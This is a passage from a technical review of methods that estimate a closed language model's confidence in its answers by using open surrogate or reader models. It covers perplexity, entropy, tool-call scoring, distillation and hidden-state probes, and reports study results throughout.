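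If we apply the earlier formula for a perfect ranking to GPT-4's accuracy on each set, the maximum area averages about 94.8%. Stated confidence closes about a third of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one, Llama 2's confidence closes 40%, and the best combination closes about half.

In the main result, Llama 2's confidence gave a larger area than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 sets. The average gain in AUROC was only 0.011, and it may be even smaller, since the paper also gives 0.650 for stated confidence. With this much data, a gain of 0.011 is too small to count as an improvement. For example, GPT-4 got 91% of the foreign policy questions right, so its AUROC there depends on a handful of errors.

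The results also varied widely by subject, which the average doesn't show. Llama 2's confidence scores had a much higher AUROC than GPT-4's own on conceptual physics (0.648 against 0.522), but a much lower one on business ethics (0.617 against 0.720). A user who relied on Llama 2 alone would have needed marked answers to find out whether its scores were better or worse than GPT-4's on a given subject.

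The gains were much larger for weaker targets. Llama 2's confidence raised the AUROC from 0.514 to 0.708 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.504 to 0.717 for text-davinci-003. Those models' stated confidence was barely better than guessing, so almost any sensible signal would have helped. Claude v1.3, whose stated confidence was nearly as good as GPT-4's, gained 0.034. The surrogate alone clearly helped with targets that couldn't state their confidence usefully, but it did only about as well as GPT-4's own stated confidence. The mixture did help with GPT-4, improving AUROC by about 0.05 without any extra requests to the model. Sampling GPT-4 five times raised AUROC further, at five times the cost.

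Llama 2's confidence scores were also poorly calibrated for GPT-4's answers. Their average ECE was 0.242, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.123 for the mixture. Llama 2 was right about 15 percentage points less often than GPT-4, so even if its confidence had matched its own accuracy, it would have been about 15 points too low on average for GPT-4.

### Do models find the same questions hard?

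Shrivastava and colleagues' main explanation is that questions difficult for one model tend to be difficult for another. Both models spread their probability over several options when a question is hard and concentrate it on one option when it is easy. Llama 2's probabilities can therefore help identify questions the closed model may get wrong, even if Llama 2 can't answer them.

As evidence, they compared which questions each model got right. The correlation with GPT-4 was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B, and the larger model was also the better surrogate. Combined with the models' overall accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the questions that Llama 2 70B got right and 53% of those it got wrong. For the 13B model, the figures are about 82% and 66%. These differences are substantial, but the surrogate still gives the wrong signal on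 many questions.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs drawn from four models on multiple-choice questions. But each model also has its own weaknesses, and *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that one model's errors don't distinguish these from the difficulty of the question. A surrogate's low confidence could mean that the question is hard for models in general or that the surrogate knows little about the subject.

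Open models' failures may overlap least with those of frontier closed models, whose uncertainty people would most like to estimate this way. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared how 12 models failed on commonsense questions with a hidden catch. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This may be partly because a model that makes few mistakes has few to share. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that open models' failures are a good guide to a frontier model's.

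### Breaking ties

The second explanation is that GPT-4 stated too few distinct confidence values to rank most of its answers against each other. It stated 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values across all 12 sets, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456. Shrivastava and colleagues tried to spread out GPT-4's numbers by raising the temperature and by telling it that it was fine to be less sure, but these changes made its answers less accurate and didn't improve the area.

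The mixture deals with this by taking a weighted average:

$$C = (1 - a)\, C_{\text{main}} + a\, C_{\text{surrogate}}$$

Here $C_{\text{main}}$ is the target's stated confidence and $a$ is the weight on the surrogate. Suppose $a = 0.001$ and GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, for which Llama 2's confidence is 0.8 and 0.4. The new scores are

$$0.999 \times 0.9 + 0.001 \times 0.8 = 0.8999$$

$$0.999 \times 0.9 + 0.001 \times 0.4 = 0.8995$$

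The two answers can now be ranked. An answer that GPT-4 rated 0.8 still comes below both, since even a surrogate confidence of 1 would only raise it to 0.8002. Because its weight is so small, Llama 2's confidence serves to rank answers that GPT-4 rated equally and has practically no other effect.

With a larger weight, the surrogate's confidence can outweigh the target's. With $a = 0.4$, the same two answers get 0.86 and 0.70, while an answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 and a surrogate confidence of 1 gets 0.88 and ranks first. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the best weight was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude. They chose these weights by comparing results over the same 12 sets, so the mixture's scores are probably slightly too high.

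Tie-breaking needs no such choice, and it gave GPT-4 an area of 83.0% and an AUROC of 0.692. It achieved 86% of the mixture's gain in area and 87% of its gain in AUROC. It also beat both signals it combines, which suggests that GPT-4's few coarse levels contained information that Llama 2's probabilities lacked. On TruthfulQA, where Llama 2's confidence was a poor guide, the mixture had a lower AUROC than stated confidence alone, while tie-breaking did slightly better than stated confidence. Tie-breaking is therefore safer for someone who doesn't know how good the surrogate is on their questions.

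Tie-breaking helps only if the target gives many answers the same confidence, as GPT-5.6-sol probably did in Sánchez's test, and the surrogate ranks the tied answers better than chance.

### When the surrogate has a different answer

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The target answers "Sydney", and the surrogate answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.95. The method gives "Sydney" a confidence of 0.95, even though the surrogate gives it a probability of at most 0.05. The method therefore reports high confidence in a wrong answer, when the surrogate's probabilities could have revealed the mistake.

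This happens because the surrogate's confidence is about the surrogate's answer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports the same problem when using a model's original version, from before it was trained to be an assistant, to correct the assistant's confidence. When the two versions chose different answers, the original version's confidence reflected the accuracy of its own choice. The assistant was usually more accurate, so copying that confidence made it underconfident.

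One response is to ignore the questions on which the models disagree when fitting the correction. *SupportCal* (2026) found that this excludes too many questions. Including a moderate share of the disagreements can improve calibration, though the benefit shrinks as the share approaches all of them. Neither method would work on a fully closed model, because both adjust the assistant's own probabilities. A more direct remedy is to give the second model the target's actual answer and measure the probability it assigns to that answer. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) does this for the actions of AI agents.

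Comparing the two answers would catch the Sydney error, but only because the surrogate got the capital right. If both models confidently answered "Sydney", the surrogate would give no warning. Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they chose at random among three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

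Choosing a surrogate involves a tradeoff. A stronger open model is likely to predict better which questions are hard for the target, but it is also more likely to share the target's misconceptions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the first effect was larger in 2023, when better models generally made better surrogates. That may not hold for newer models trained on much of the same text.

### When the question is beyond the surrogate

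The opposite problem arises with questions that are too hard for the surrogate but easy for the target. A small model that can't solve an integral may give its best guess a probability of 0.3, and a frontier model's correct solution then gets a confidence of 0.3. One such question does little harm, but if most are like this, the surrogate can't separate the questions the target will get right from those it will get wrong.

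Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions at ten levels of difficulty. The surrogate has a confidence of 0.9 on levels 1 to 4, which it can answer, and 0.3 on the rest. The target gets levels 1 to 8 right and levels 9 and 10 wrong. Half of the target's right answers then have a higher confidence than its wrong ones, and the other half tie with them, so the AUROC is 0.75. If levels 1 to 4 are then removed for being too easy, every remaining question has a confidence of 0.3. The AUROC falls to 0.5 even though neither model has changed, because the surrogate's confidence only separated the easy questions from the rest.

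TruthfulQA may be a real example of questions that are hard for one model but not for the other. GPT-4 got 83.6% of the questions right and Llama 2 got 52.4%, so on at least 31% of them GPT-4 was right and Llama 2 was wrong. Llama 2's probabilities ranked its own answers well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but the AUROC fell to about 0.54 for GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

The abstract algebra results suggest the opposite. Llama 2 got 24% of those questions right, no better than guessing among four options, while GPT-4 got 48%. Llama 2's confidence still predicted whether GPT-4's answers were correct with an AUROC of about 0.62, slightly better than the 0.599 from GPT-4's stated confidence. This supports the idea that a model can detect difficulty in questions it can't answer. But the set has only 100 questions, which makes the standard error nearly 0.06, so the result is weak evidence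 either way.

### A small stand-in on hard questions

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker second model on much harder questions. It took answers from models such as GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B, and used Qwen3-VL-8B as a stand-in. The stand-in answered each question five times, and the paper treated low semantic entropy across those answers as a sign that the target model was right. The 1,376 text examples included olympiad mathematics, doctoral-level science and obscure facts. The paper favored benchmarks on which strong models get between 20% and 80% right, which excludes most of the easy questions that a small stand-in can recognize.

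The stand-in's confidence had an AUROC of 0.467, no better than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.340, worse than always reporting the average accuracy, which never scores above 0.25. The errors were still predictable to some extent, since a model that Hayes and colleagues had trained on graded answers reached an AUROC of 0.863 on the full test set, which also included questions with images.

They also counted how many of the stand-in's five answers matched the target's, which gave an AUROC of 0.466. This is a weaker test because answers matched only if their texts were identical apart from minor formatting. Two long answers that reach the same conclusion would almost never match.

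Sampling the target model itself did hardly any better than using a stand-in, which suggests that the stand-in's weakness isn't the only reason for these results. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B on 700 hard questions and used their semantic entropy to predict that same model's errors. The AUROC was 0.476, and it stayed below 0.5 with 20 and 40 samples. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.489. The same procedure gave 0.740 on TriviaQA, so it worked on short, easier questions.

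Hayes and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure. The same errors may recur in every sample, and the small model that groups answers by meaning may handle several paragraphs of reasoning badly because it was trained on pairs of short sentences. Both problems would affect a strong stand-in too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the gap in ability between the stand-in and the target. It also isn't a direct retest of Shrivastava and colleagues' method, because it measured entropy over sampled answers, whereas they used the probability of a single letter.

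The 2023 results came from questions that GPT-4 answered correctly about three-quarters of the time and Llama 2 more than half the time, so many of the questions were easy for both models. Current frontier models get nearly all such questions right, and their remaining errors are mostly on questions where a small model is guessing. This removes the main reason for expecting a small surrogate to work with a frontier model.

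Using a larger open model does not guarantee reliable confidence scores either. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-3.8 to score the final actions of agents built on models such as GPT-5.5. The AUROC was 0.47 on software tasks, 0.46 on tasks that require long sequences of specialized skills, and 0.61 on office workflows. The scores on software tasks looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, but only because they clustered near the agents' average success rate.

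Anyone who wants to pair a small open model with a frontier model should therefore first measure AUROC on their own questions, and separately on the hard ones. Three hundred marked answers, half of them wrong, are enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.6 from guessing, because the standard error is about 0.03.

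## What do a second model's probabilities say about an answer it reads?

In the previous section's example, "Sydney" got a confidence of 0.95 because the surrogate was confident in a different answer, "Canberra". A reader model avoids this mistake because it receives the question and the target's exact answer, and the estimate comes from the probabilities it gives to the words of that answer. A reader that puts most of its probability on "Canberra" might give "Sydney" 0.03, which would be a clear sign that the answer may be wrong.

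Reading an answer also takes less computation than writing one. A model has to run again for each token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it. But it can read an existing answer in one pass, which produces a probability distribution for every position in the text. One can then look up the probability of each token the target wrote, or use the hidden states from the same pass instead. The second model has to be open, since current closed models don't let outsiders look up the probability of text they supply.

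### Perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn the reader's probabilities into two scores. If the target's answer $y$ has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and $p_R$ is the reader's probability, the cross-model perplexity is

$$\text{CMP}(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_R(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

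A second model's perplexity on an answer is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the answer's tokens. A high perplexity means these probabilities are low, which suggests an error. Suppose the second model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.009, so the perplexity is 4.8, the same as if each token had a probability of about 0.21. If the third probability were 0.8 instead, the perplexity would be only 1.4.

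The second score, cross-model entropy, ignores which token the target chose and measures how widely the reader's probability is spread at each position:

$$\text{CME}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} p_R(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log p_R(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the reader assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, "Sydney" 0.03 and "Melbourne" 0.02, the entropy is a low 0.23, whichever city the target named. The perplexity is 1.05 for "Canberra" but 33 for the wrong answer "Sydney", so only perplexity would reveal the error.

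Perplexity has its own weakness, since it also rises when a correct answer has unexpected wording. This may explain an odd result on TriviaQA questions that came with a passage to read. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers from another open model, OLMo-7B, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.466, while its entropy had an AUROC of 0.843. OLMo's own perplexity scored even lower, at 0.429, so something about the form of its answers probably caused the low scores.

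### How well the two scores rank answers

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. One model answered up to 2,000 questions from each set and another read the answers. Besides MMLU and TriviaQA, they used GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems for which the models wrote out their reasoning. The table gives the average AUROC over the pairs in which the reader was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the target:

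| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA alone | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Target's semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Reader's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Reader's entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Reader's yes/no verdict on the answer | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
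| Whether the reader's own answer matches | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

On MMLU, the reader's perplexity was clearly better than the target's own entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.727 compared with 0.595 over all 15 pairs, including those with similar accuracy. MMLU also gives a fairly clean test of whether reading the answer helps. Each answer is a single-token letter, so the reader's entropy depends only on the question, like a surrogate's confidence. The reader's perplexity also depends on the target's letter, and its average AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of the reader's entropy.

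On TriviaQA, the target model's own signals often did better than the second model's. With passages, Llama-3-8B's perplexity on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers. Without passages, the average AUROC over all pairs was 0.779 for the target's entropy and 0.750 for the second model's perplexity. This fits the earlier finding that token probabilities are quite informative for models that answer directly. Customers of a closed model usually can't get its token probabilities, though, so a second model's perplexity may still be useful to them.

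The reader's perplexity mainly helps detect errors that the reader doesn't share. When Llama-3-8B read OLMo's MMLU answers, its average perplexity was 154 times as high on questions that only OLMo got wrong as on questions that both got right. OLMo's own entropy hardly differed between the two groups. If both models put most of their probability on "Sydney", the reader's perplexity is low and the error goes undetected, as it would with a surrogate.

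The GSM8K results were weak partly because a single wrong step has little effect on an average over a long answer. If the reader assigns each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Changing one of those probabilities to 0.01 raises the perplexity only to 1.16. Scoring just the final number doesn't solve the problem, because a reader with the faulty reasoning in its context may assign a high probability to the number that follows from it. On eight pairs, scoring the final number alone gave an AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.663 for the full text.

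Having the reader solve the GSM8K problem itself and comparing the answers worked much better, with a score of 0.898. This takes more compute because the reader has to write out a full solution. On MMLU, the comparison did slightly better than perplexity and took about as much compute, since it needs only one token.

A bigger problem with applying these results to frontier models is that the reader was at least as accurate as the target in every pair. Someone with an open model more accurate than the closed one could use the open model's answers instead. Gorbett and Jana did not test the more common case of a weak reader and a strong target.

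In all five pairs across the question sets where the reader was at most about 3 points more accurate than the target, the target's own entropy beat the reader's perplexity, with an average AUROC of 0.76 against 0.56. These pairs are the closest substitute for a direct test, and they cast doubt on Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that a different model of similar ability is enough. Gorbett and Jana drew that conclusion after finding no correlation on MMLU between the reader's advantage in accuracy and the AUROC of its perplexity.

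### Scoring an agent's tool calls

Zhao and colleagues tested readers that were smaller than most of their targets. The targets were AI agents, which act by writing calls to software tools, such as a database query or an order to refund a customer. Two of the five agents used closed models from one family and the other three used open models. The paper does not name any of these models. The main readers were Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. They received the same request and tool descriptions as the agent, plus the call it proposed. The researchers graded each call by running it or comparing it with a reference, without using a language model.

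Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 30 dollars and the agent writes a call with the amount 50 and the currency USD. Zhao and colleagues describe four ways to score such a call:

- **Argument likelihood** is the reader's log probability for the values in the call, here "50" and "USD". It leaves out the brackets and field names, which are easy to predict.
- **Request contrast** is the log probability of a value minus its log probability when the reader doesn't see the customer's request:

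$$\log p_R(\text{value} \mid \text{request}, \text{tools}) - \log p_R(\text{value} \mid \text{tools})$$

- **Yes/no verdict** is the True/False method described earlier, with the reader answering "yes" or "no" about the agent's call.
- **Tool choice** checks whether the reader prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

The request contrast corrects for values that are likely regardless of what the customer wants. "USD" might have a probability of 0.9 with or without the request, so it contributes nothing. The correct amount, "30", might go from 0.01 without the request to 0.6 with it, which gives a contrast of 4.1. The wrong amount might stay at 0.02 and get a contrast of zero.

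No single score was best for every kind of action. The table shows the AUROC with Qwen3-32B as the reader, with dashes where Zhao and colleagues give no value because the score did not apply:

| Kind of action | Argument likelihood | Request contrast | Yes/no verdict | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | – | – | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| Short function calls (BFCL v3) | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.636 |
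| Nested function calls (NESTFUL) | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.594 | 0.620 |
| Calls with a required value withheld | 0.573 | – | 0.517 | 0.528 |
| Simple function calls (xLAM) | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.710 |

The verdict did best when an action had to be judged as a whole, and argument likelihood did best when errors were likely to be in particular values. On a set where the main risk was choosing the wrong tool, comparing tools scored 0.681 and the verdict scored 0.592. A company often won't know which errors to expect, so averaging the rankings from the verdict and argument likelihood can help. In the six settings where both applied, the average scored at most 0.019 below the best score, while always using just one of them scored up to 0.18 below it.

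A higher argument likelihood can also indicate a wrong call. If most calls use a default value but the customer wants something unusual, the reading model may assign the wrong call a higher likelihood. Zhao and colleagues therefore used labeled examples to decide whether a high likelihood should count for or against a call. They describe the method as training-free, and the reading model does not need training, but someone who skips this check could trust the worst calls most.

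### Is it better to read probabilities or ask for a number?

Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a judgment from Qwen3-32B. Given an action, the model either wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 or gave a yes/no verdict, from which they took the token probability. The token probability had a higher AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets, and by 0.02 on the sixth, where a required value was missing. Both judgments came from the same model, so greater ability can't explain the difference. Writing a number seems to lose information that the token probabilities contain.

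A reader may beat the target's stated confidence by less. Pooled over 2,439 actions from five datasets, the smaller reader's verdict improved on the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). This pool excludes the dataset with missing values, where the verdict was close to guessing.

The gain was much larger on hard programming problems, where the verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that code is easier to judge than to write. But the test had only 139 problems. The reader was also a large open model, so the result is not evidence that a small reader can check a frontier model's code. On database queries, the AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.733 for a large reader and 0.715 for the agent's stated confidence.

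For simple function calls, the request contrast beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28 for all three agents outside the closed family. The gains were largest for agents whose stated confidence was close to guessing. On another set of function calls, the same three agents' stated confidence was better, and the verdict only tied with it. As with surrogates, much of the benefit depends on how poor the target's own confidence is.

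Results for self-consistency were similar. The two closed agents wrote the same call again in 94% to 96% of repeated samples, so agreement was poor at separating correct calls from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62. The reader's request contrast had an AUROC 0.19 higher for one agent and 0.14 higher for the other. Two of the open agents varied their calls more. Self-consistency reached 0.76 to 0.81 for them, and the reader did not clearly beat it. The reader still used less compute, since it needed one or two passes rather than five new calls from the agent.

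These AUROCs correspond to modest but useful gains in accuracy. In one sample of simple function calls, 37% were correct, and keeping only the half with the highest verdict scores raised this to 52%. On the BFCL calls, combining the verdict with argument likelihood raised accuracy from 69% to 74%.

The verdict's success here seems to conflict with the results of Gorbett and Jana, whose readers' verdicts were barely better than guessing on MMLU and TriviaQA. Reader size probably explains part of the difference, because their readers had at most 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave significantly better verdicts than Qwen3-14B in six of nine comparisons. For argument likelihood, the two models' scores were within 0.015 of each other in all six comparisons. A small reader may therefore be able to spot an unlikely value but not to judge whether a whole answer is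 right.

Verdicts also depend on how one obtains them. On simple function calls, the verdict performed as well as the agent's stated confidence when the reader generated its next token freely, but fell to near chance when the researchers supplied "yes" and "no" and compared their probabilities. Gorbett and Jana's average score for verdicts on GSM8K also varied, from 0.603 in their main comparison to 0.463 in a separate test on eight of the pairs.

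None of these scores can detect an error if the reader doesn't see the evidence for it. If an agent refunds the right amount to an account that was closed yesterday, and the conversation doesn't mention the closure, the call will look correct. Zhao and colleagues ruled out tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, as a test of individual calls because many of its failures come from steps the agent left out, which a method that scores only the agent's actual calls can't detect.

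### Training the reader to imitate the target

Another way to deal with differences in wording is to make the reader write more like the target. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, did this for GPT-4 and two open targets. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Their procedure has three steps:

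1. Choose 100 prompts, half from the question set used for testing and half from real chatbot conversations. Sample 15 answers to each from the target, and keep the one sampled at almost zero temperature plus the nine good-quality answers most similar to it.
2. Train a small open model, usually a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, to predict these 1,000 answers token by token. Alongside it, train a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the imitator's answers from the target's. The imitator also gets credit for answers that fool the discriminator.
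3. Have the imitator read each new answer from the target, and compute a score from its logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities.

At each position, Cui and colleagues keep the $K$ largest logits, replace any negative ones with zero, and treat the results $\alpha_k$ as amounts of evidence for each token. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

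One measure is high when all the logits are low. The method multiplies it by a second measure, similar to entropy, of how evenly the evidence is spread over the possible tokens. It then averages the product over the fifth of the answer's tokens where the product is highest.

It isn't obvious why this should measure missing knowledge. Logits of 18 and 2 give an $EU$ of 0.09, and logits of 28 and 12 give 0.05, but the token probabilities are the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits. Training a model to predict tokens doesn't directly determine the overall level of its logits. In practice, the logit score did somewhat better on GPT-4's answers than plain entropy from the same imitator, with an average AUROC of 0.732 compared with 0.702. For Qwen3-32B's answers, the averages were 0.700 and 0.691, but entropy did better on two of the three question sets.

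For GPT-4, the imitator had an AUROC of 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on BioASQ's biomedical questions and 0.689 on TriviaQA, an average of 0.732. The best alternative that Cui and colleagues tested, which compares ten samples from GPT-4, averaged 0.620. The difference is 0.11, which they report as a relative improvement of 18.2%. They did not compare the imitator with GPT-4's stated confidence.

Most of the gain seems to come from having a second model read the answer rather than from distillation. Before distillation, the same 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.778 on GPT-4's TruthfulQA answers, compared with 0.661 for the sampling method. Distillation added only 0.03 of the total gain of about 0.15, and it added 0.02 to 0.03 for the two open target models. On Llama 2 70B's answers, the distilled 3-billion-parameter reader did slightly better than distilled readers with 1 billion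 and 8 billion parameters.

A perfect copy of the target would be no more useful than the target's own token probabilities, because it would give each answer the same probability as the target does, including a high one for "Sydney" if the target makes that mistake. The imitator beat Llama 2 70B's own probabilities on all three question sets, by 0.14 on TruthfulQA, so it must have differed from the target in useful ways. Distillation may help by removing irrelevant differences in style, but too much of it could also remove the independence that lets a second model detect errors.

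### Why scores fail on long agent tasks

Much of the evidence so far concerns a short answer or a single call. In October 2026, King and colleagues tested whether a reader's probabilities could predict an agent's success on whole tasks that took many steps. Although they called the reader, Qwen-3.8, a surrogate, it read the agent's own final action. They scored that action by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is one divided by the cross-model perplexity. As the previous section mentioned, these scores were no better than guessing on software tasks and on tasks requiring specialized skills, and only modestly better on office workflows.

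King and colleagues computed confidence from the final action, the first action, the least likely action and the average over all actions, each with and without the adjustment for length. None of these eight versions did well on all three kinds of task, so the choice of the final action wasn't the only problem. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 on software tasks, from 0.46 to 0.58 on skills and from 0.49 to 0.62 on office workflows. The versions without the adjustment also gave nearly every task a confidence of almost zero.

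*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an uncertainty estimate for an agent should cover the whole sequence of steps, whereas most earlier methods scored one answer. Taking the average or minimum of the step scores isn't enough, because it ignores how the steps affect each other. One agent may make an unlikely call, get an error message and correct itself, while another makes 50 ordinary calls while working on the wrong file. The first agent would get a worse likelihood score, even though the second one failed. The model reading the steps also can't see the private reasoning of many closed agents, so it can give a sensible action a low probability.

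Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined scores for individual steps to predict whether a whole task would succeed. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, the AUROC was 0.39 using the average score and 0.47 using the lowest, while the number of steps alone gave 0.61. Results were better on command-line tasks (0.64) and on 149 customer-service conversations (0.68). The approach therefore doesn't always fail on long tasks, but good results on individual calls don't guarantee good results on the whole task.

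King and colleagues also asked Qwen-3.8 directly how likely the agent was to have succeeded. Its answers had AUROCs of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60 on software, skills and office tasks, and the first two are much better than those of the same model's action probabilities. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that probabilities did better than stated confidence, because they used the probability of a yes/no verdict, while King and colleagues used the likelihood of the action. An action can be a likely thing for an agent to write without being correct.

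None of these studies tested the token probability of a verdict on King and colleagues' tasks. The closest test had Qwen-3.8 reason about each task ten times and counted how often it judged the agent successful. This gave 0.54 on software, 0.60 on skills and 0.62 on office workflows, no better overall than asking once for a number. Token probabilities might do better, since ten judgments allow only 11 different scores. But the model reading the work would still have to find the step that mattered, and the results from the ten judgments suggest that Qwen-3.8 often couldn't.

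## What do an open model's hidden states reveal about a closed model's answer?

A reader model computes its hidden states in the same forward pass as its token probabilities, but the hidden states contain far more numbers. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A probe trained on answers marked correct or incorrect may therefore detect signs of an error that hardly affect the probabilities.

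Liu and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. They separated the target model from the "tool" model, their term for the model that supplies the hidden states.

### The procedure

Someone who wants to check a closed model this way would take six steps:

1. Send the closed model a set of questions with known answers, and save its replies.
2. Mark each reply right or wrong. For short free-form answers, Liu and colleagues did this automatically, by measuring how many words the reply shared with the reference answer.
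3. Pass each question, followed by the closed model's reply, through an open reader model.
4. Save the reader's hidden states at chosen layers and positions. Liu and colleagues mostly used the middle layer, at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. The middle layer generally worked better than the last one.
5. Train a classifier to predict the marks. Liu and colleagues kept the 300 numbers most closely related to the marks, added some measures based on the reader's token probabilities, and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
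6. For each new question, pass the closed model's answer through the same reader and apply the classifier.

If $h_R(x, y)$ stands for the hidden states of reader $R$ on question $x$ and answer $y$, and $f$ for the classifier, the confidence estimate is

$$g(x, y) = f\left(h_R(x, y)\right)$$

The open model receives only the text of the closed model's answer. If two closed models both reply "Sydney" to the same question, they get the same score, even if one was guessing and the other would have given that answer every time. The method can therefore detect signs in the open model's hidden states that an answer is wrong, but not the closed model's own uncertainty unless it shows in the text.

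### What a different reader costs

Liu and colleagues treated open target models as closed to measure what is lost by using another model's hidden states. Their white-box version uses the target's own hidden states and probabilities, the grey-box version uses only its probabilities, and the black-box version uses a different model as the reader. The table compares the white-box and black-box versions by AUROC. CoQA contains questions about a passage, and the translations are from French to English.

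| Target | Reader | TriviaQA | CoQA | Translation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Itself | 0.882 | 0.762 | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.879 | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.765 |
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 0.897 | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.719 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma-7B | 0.925 | 0.848 | 0.792 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.830 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma-7B | 0.843 | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.766 |

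The different reader did worse in seven of the 12 comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.068, and better in the other five, by 0.008 to 0.041. On average it did worse by 0.013, a small loss given that it doesn't need access to the target.

However, the results varied with the target model. Gemma-7B did better than Llama 2 7B at judging Llama 2's answers on all four tasks, possibly because it knew more of the answers. But it did worse than Llama 3 8B at judging Llama 3's answers on all four, by 0.041 on average. On three of those tasks, it also did worse than the entropy of Llama 3's own token probabilities, which needs no training. For a closed model's customer, semantic entropy from repeated samples is a fairer comparison, and Gemma-7B beat it by 0.017 on TriviaQA and by 0.19 on translation.

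The grading may partly explain the 0.925 for Llama 2's trivia answers. Grading by shared words can mark a long answer wrong even if it contains the right name, so a classifier could score well by learning to recognize long answers.

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the reader while keeping the target fixed, and larger readers did better. Even the small Gemma-2B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than a classifier trained on Llama 2's own token probabilities did. The classifiers also worked fairly well on new kinds of question. Training on TriviaQA and testing on CoQA, or the reverse, lowered the black-box AUROC by 0.008 to 0.037.

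### When the answer comes with a document

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, May 2026) found a much smaller advantage for larger readers. The study collected 72,135 examples from five datasets and used 70% of them for training. Each example has a source text and a statement or answer that may or may not agree with it. The main test was RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that six models, including GPT-4, wrote from documents they were given.

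Singh and colleagues calculated 18 kinds of signal instead of using the hidden states directly. Several measure how much each of the reader's attention heads draws on the source document while the reader processes the answer, and how widely that attention is spread. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Other signals measure the size of the hidden states at each layer and how early in the layers the next-word prediction settles. The researchers fed the resulting numbers, between 491 and 2,135 per example depending on the reader, into a combination of four types of classifier.

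The table shows the AUROC for the seven readers. The RAGTruth scores are for classifiers trained only on RAGTruth, which scored higher on it than classifiers trained on all five datasets. MedHallu tests medical answers, and LLM-AggreFact is a collection of 12,948 examples that were not used in training.

| Reader | RAGTruth | MedHallu | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.743 |
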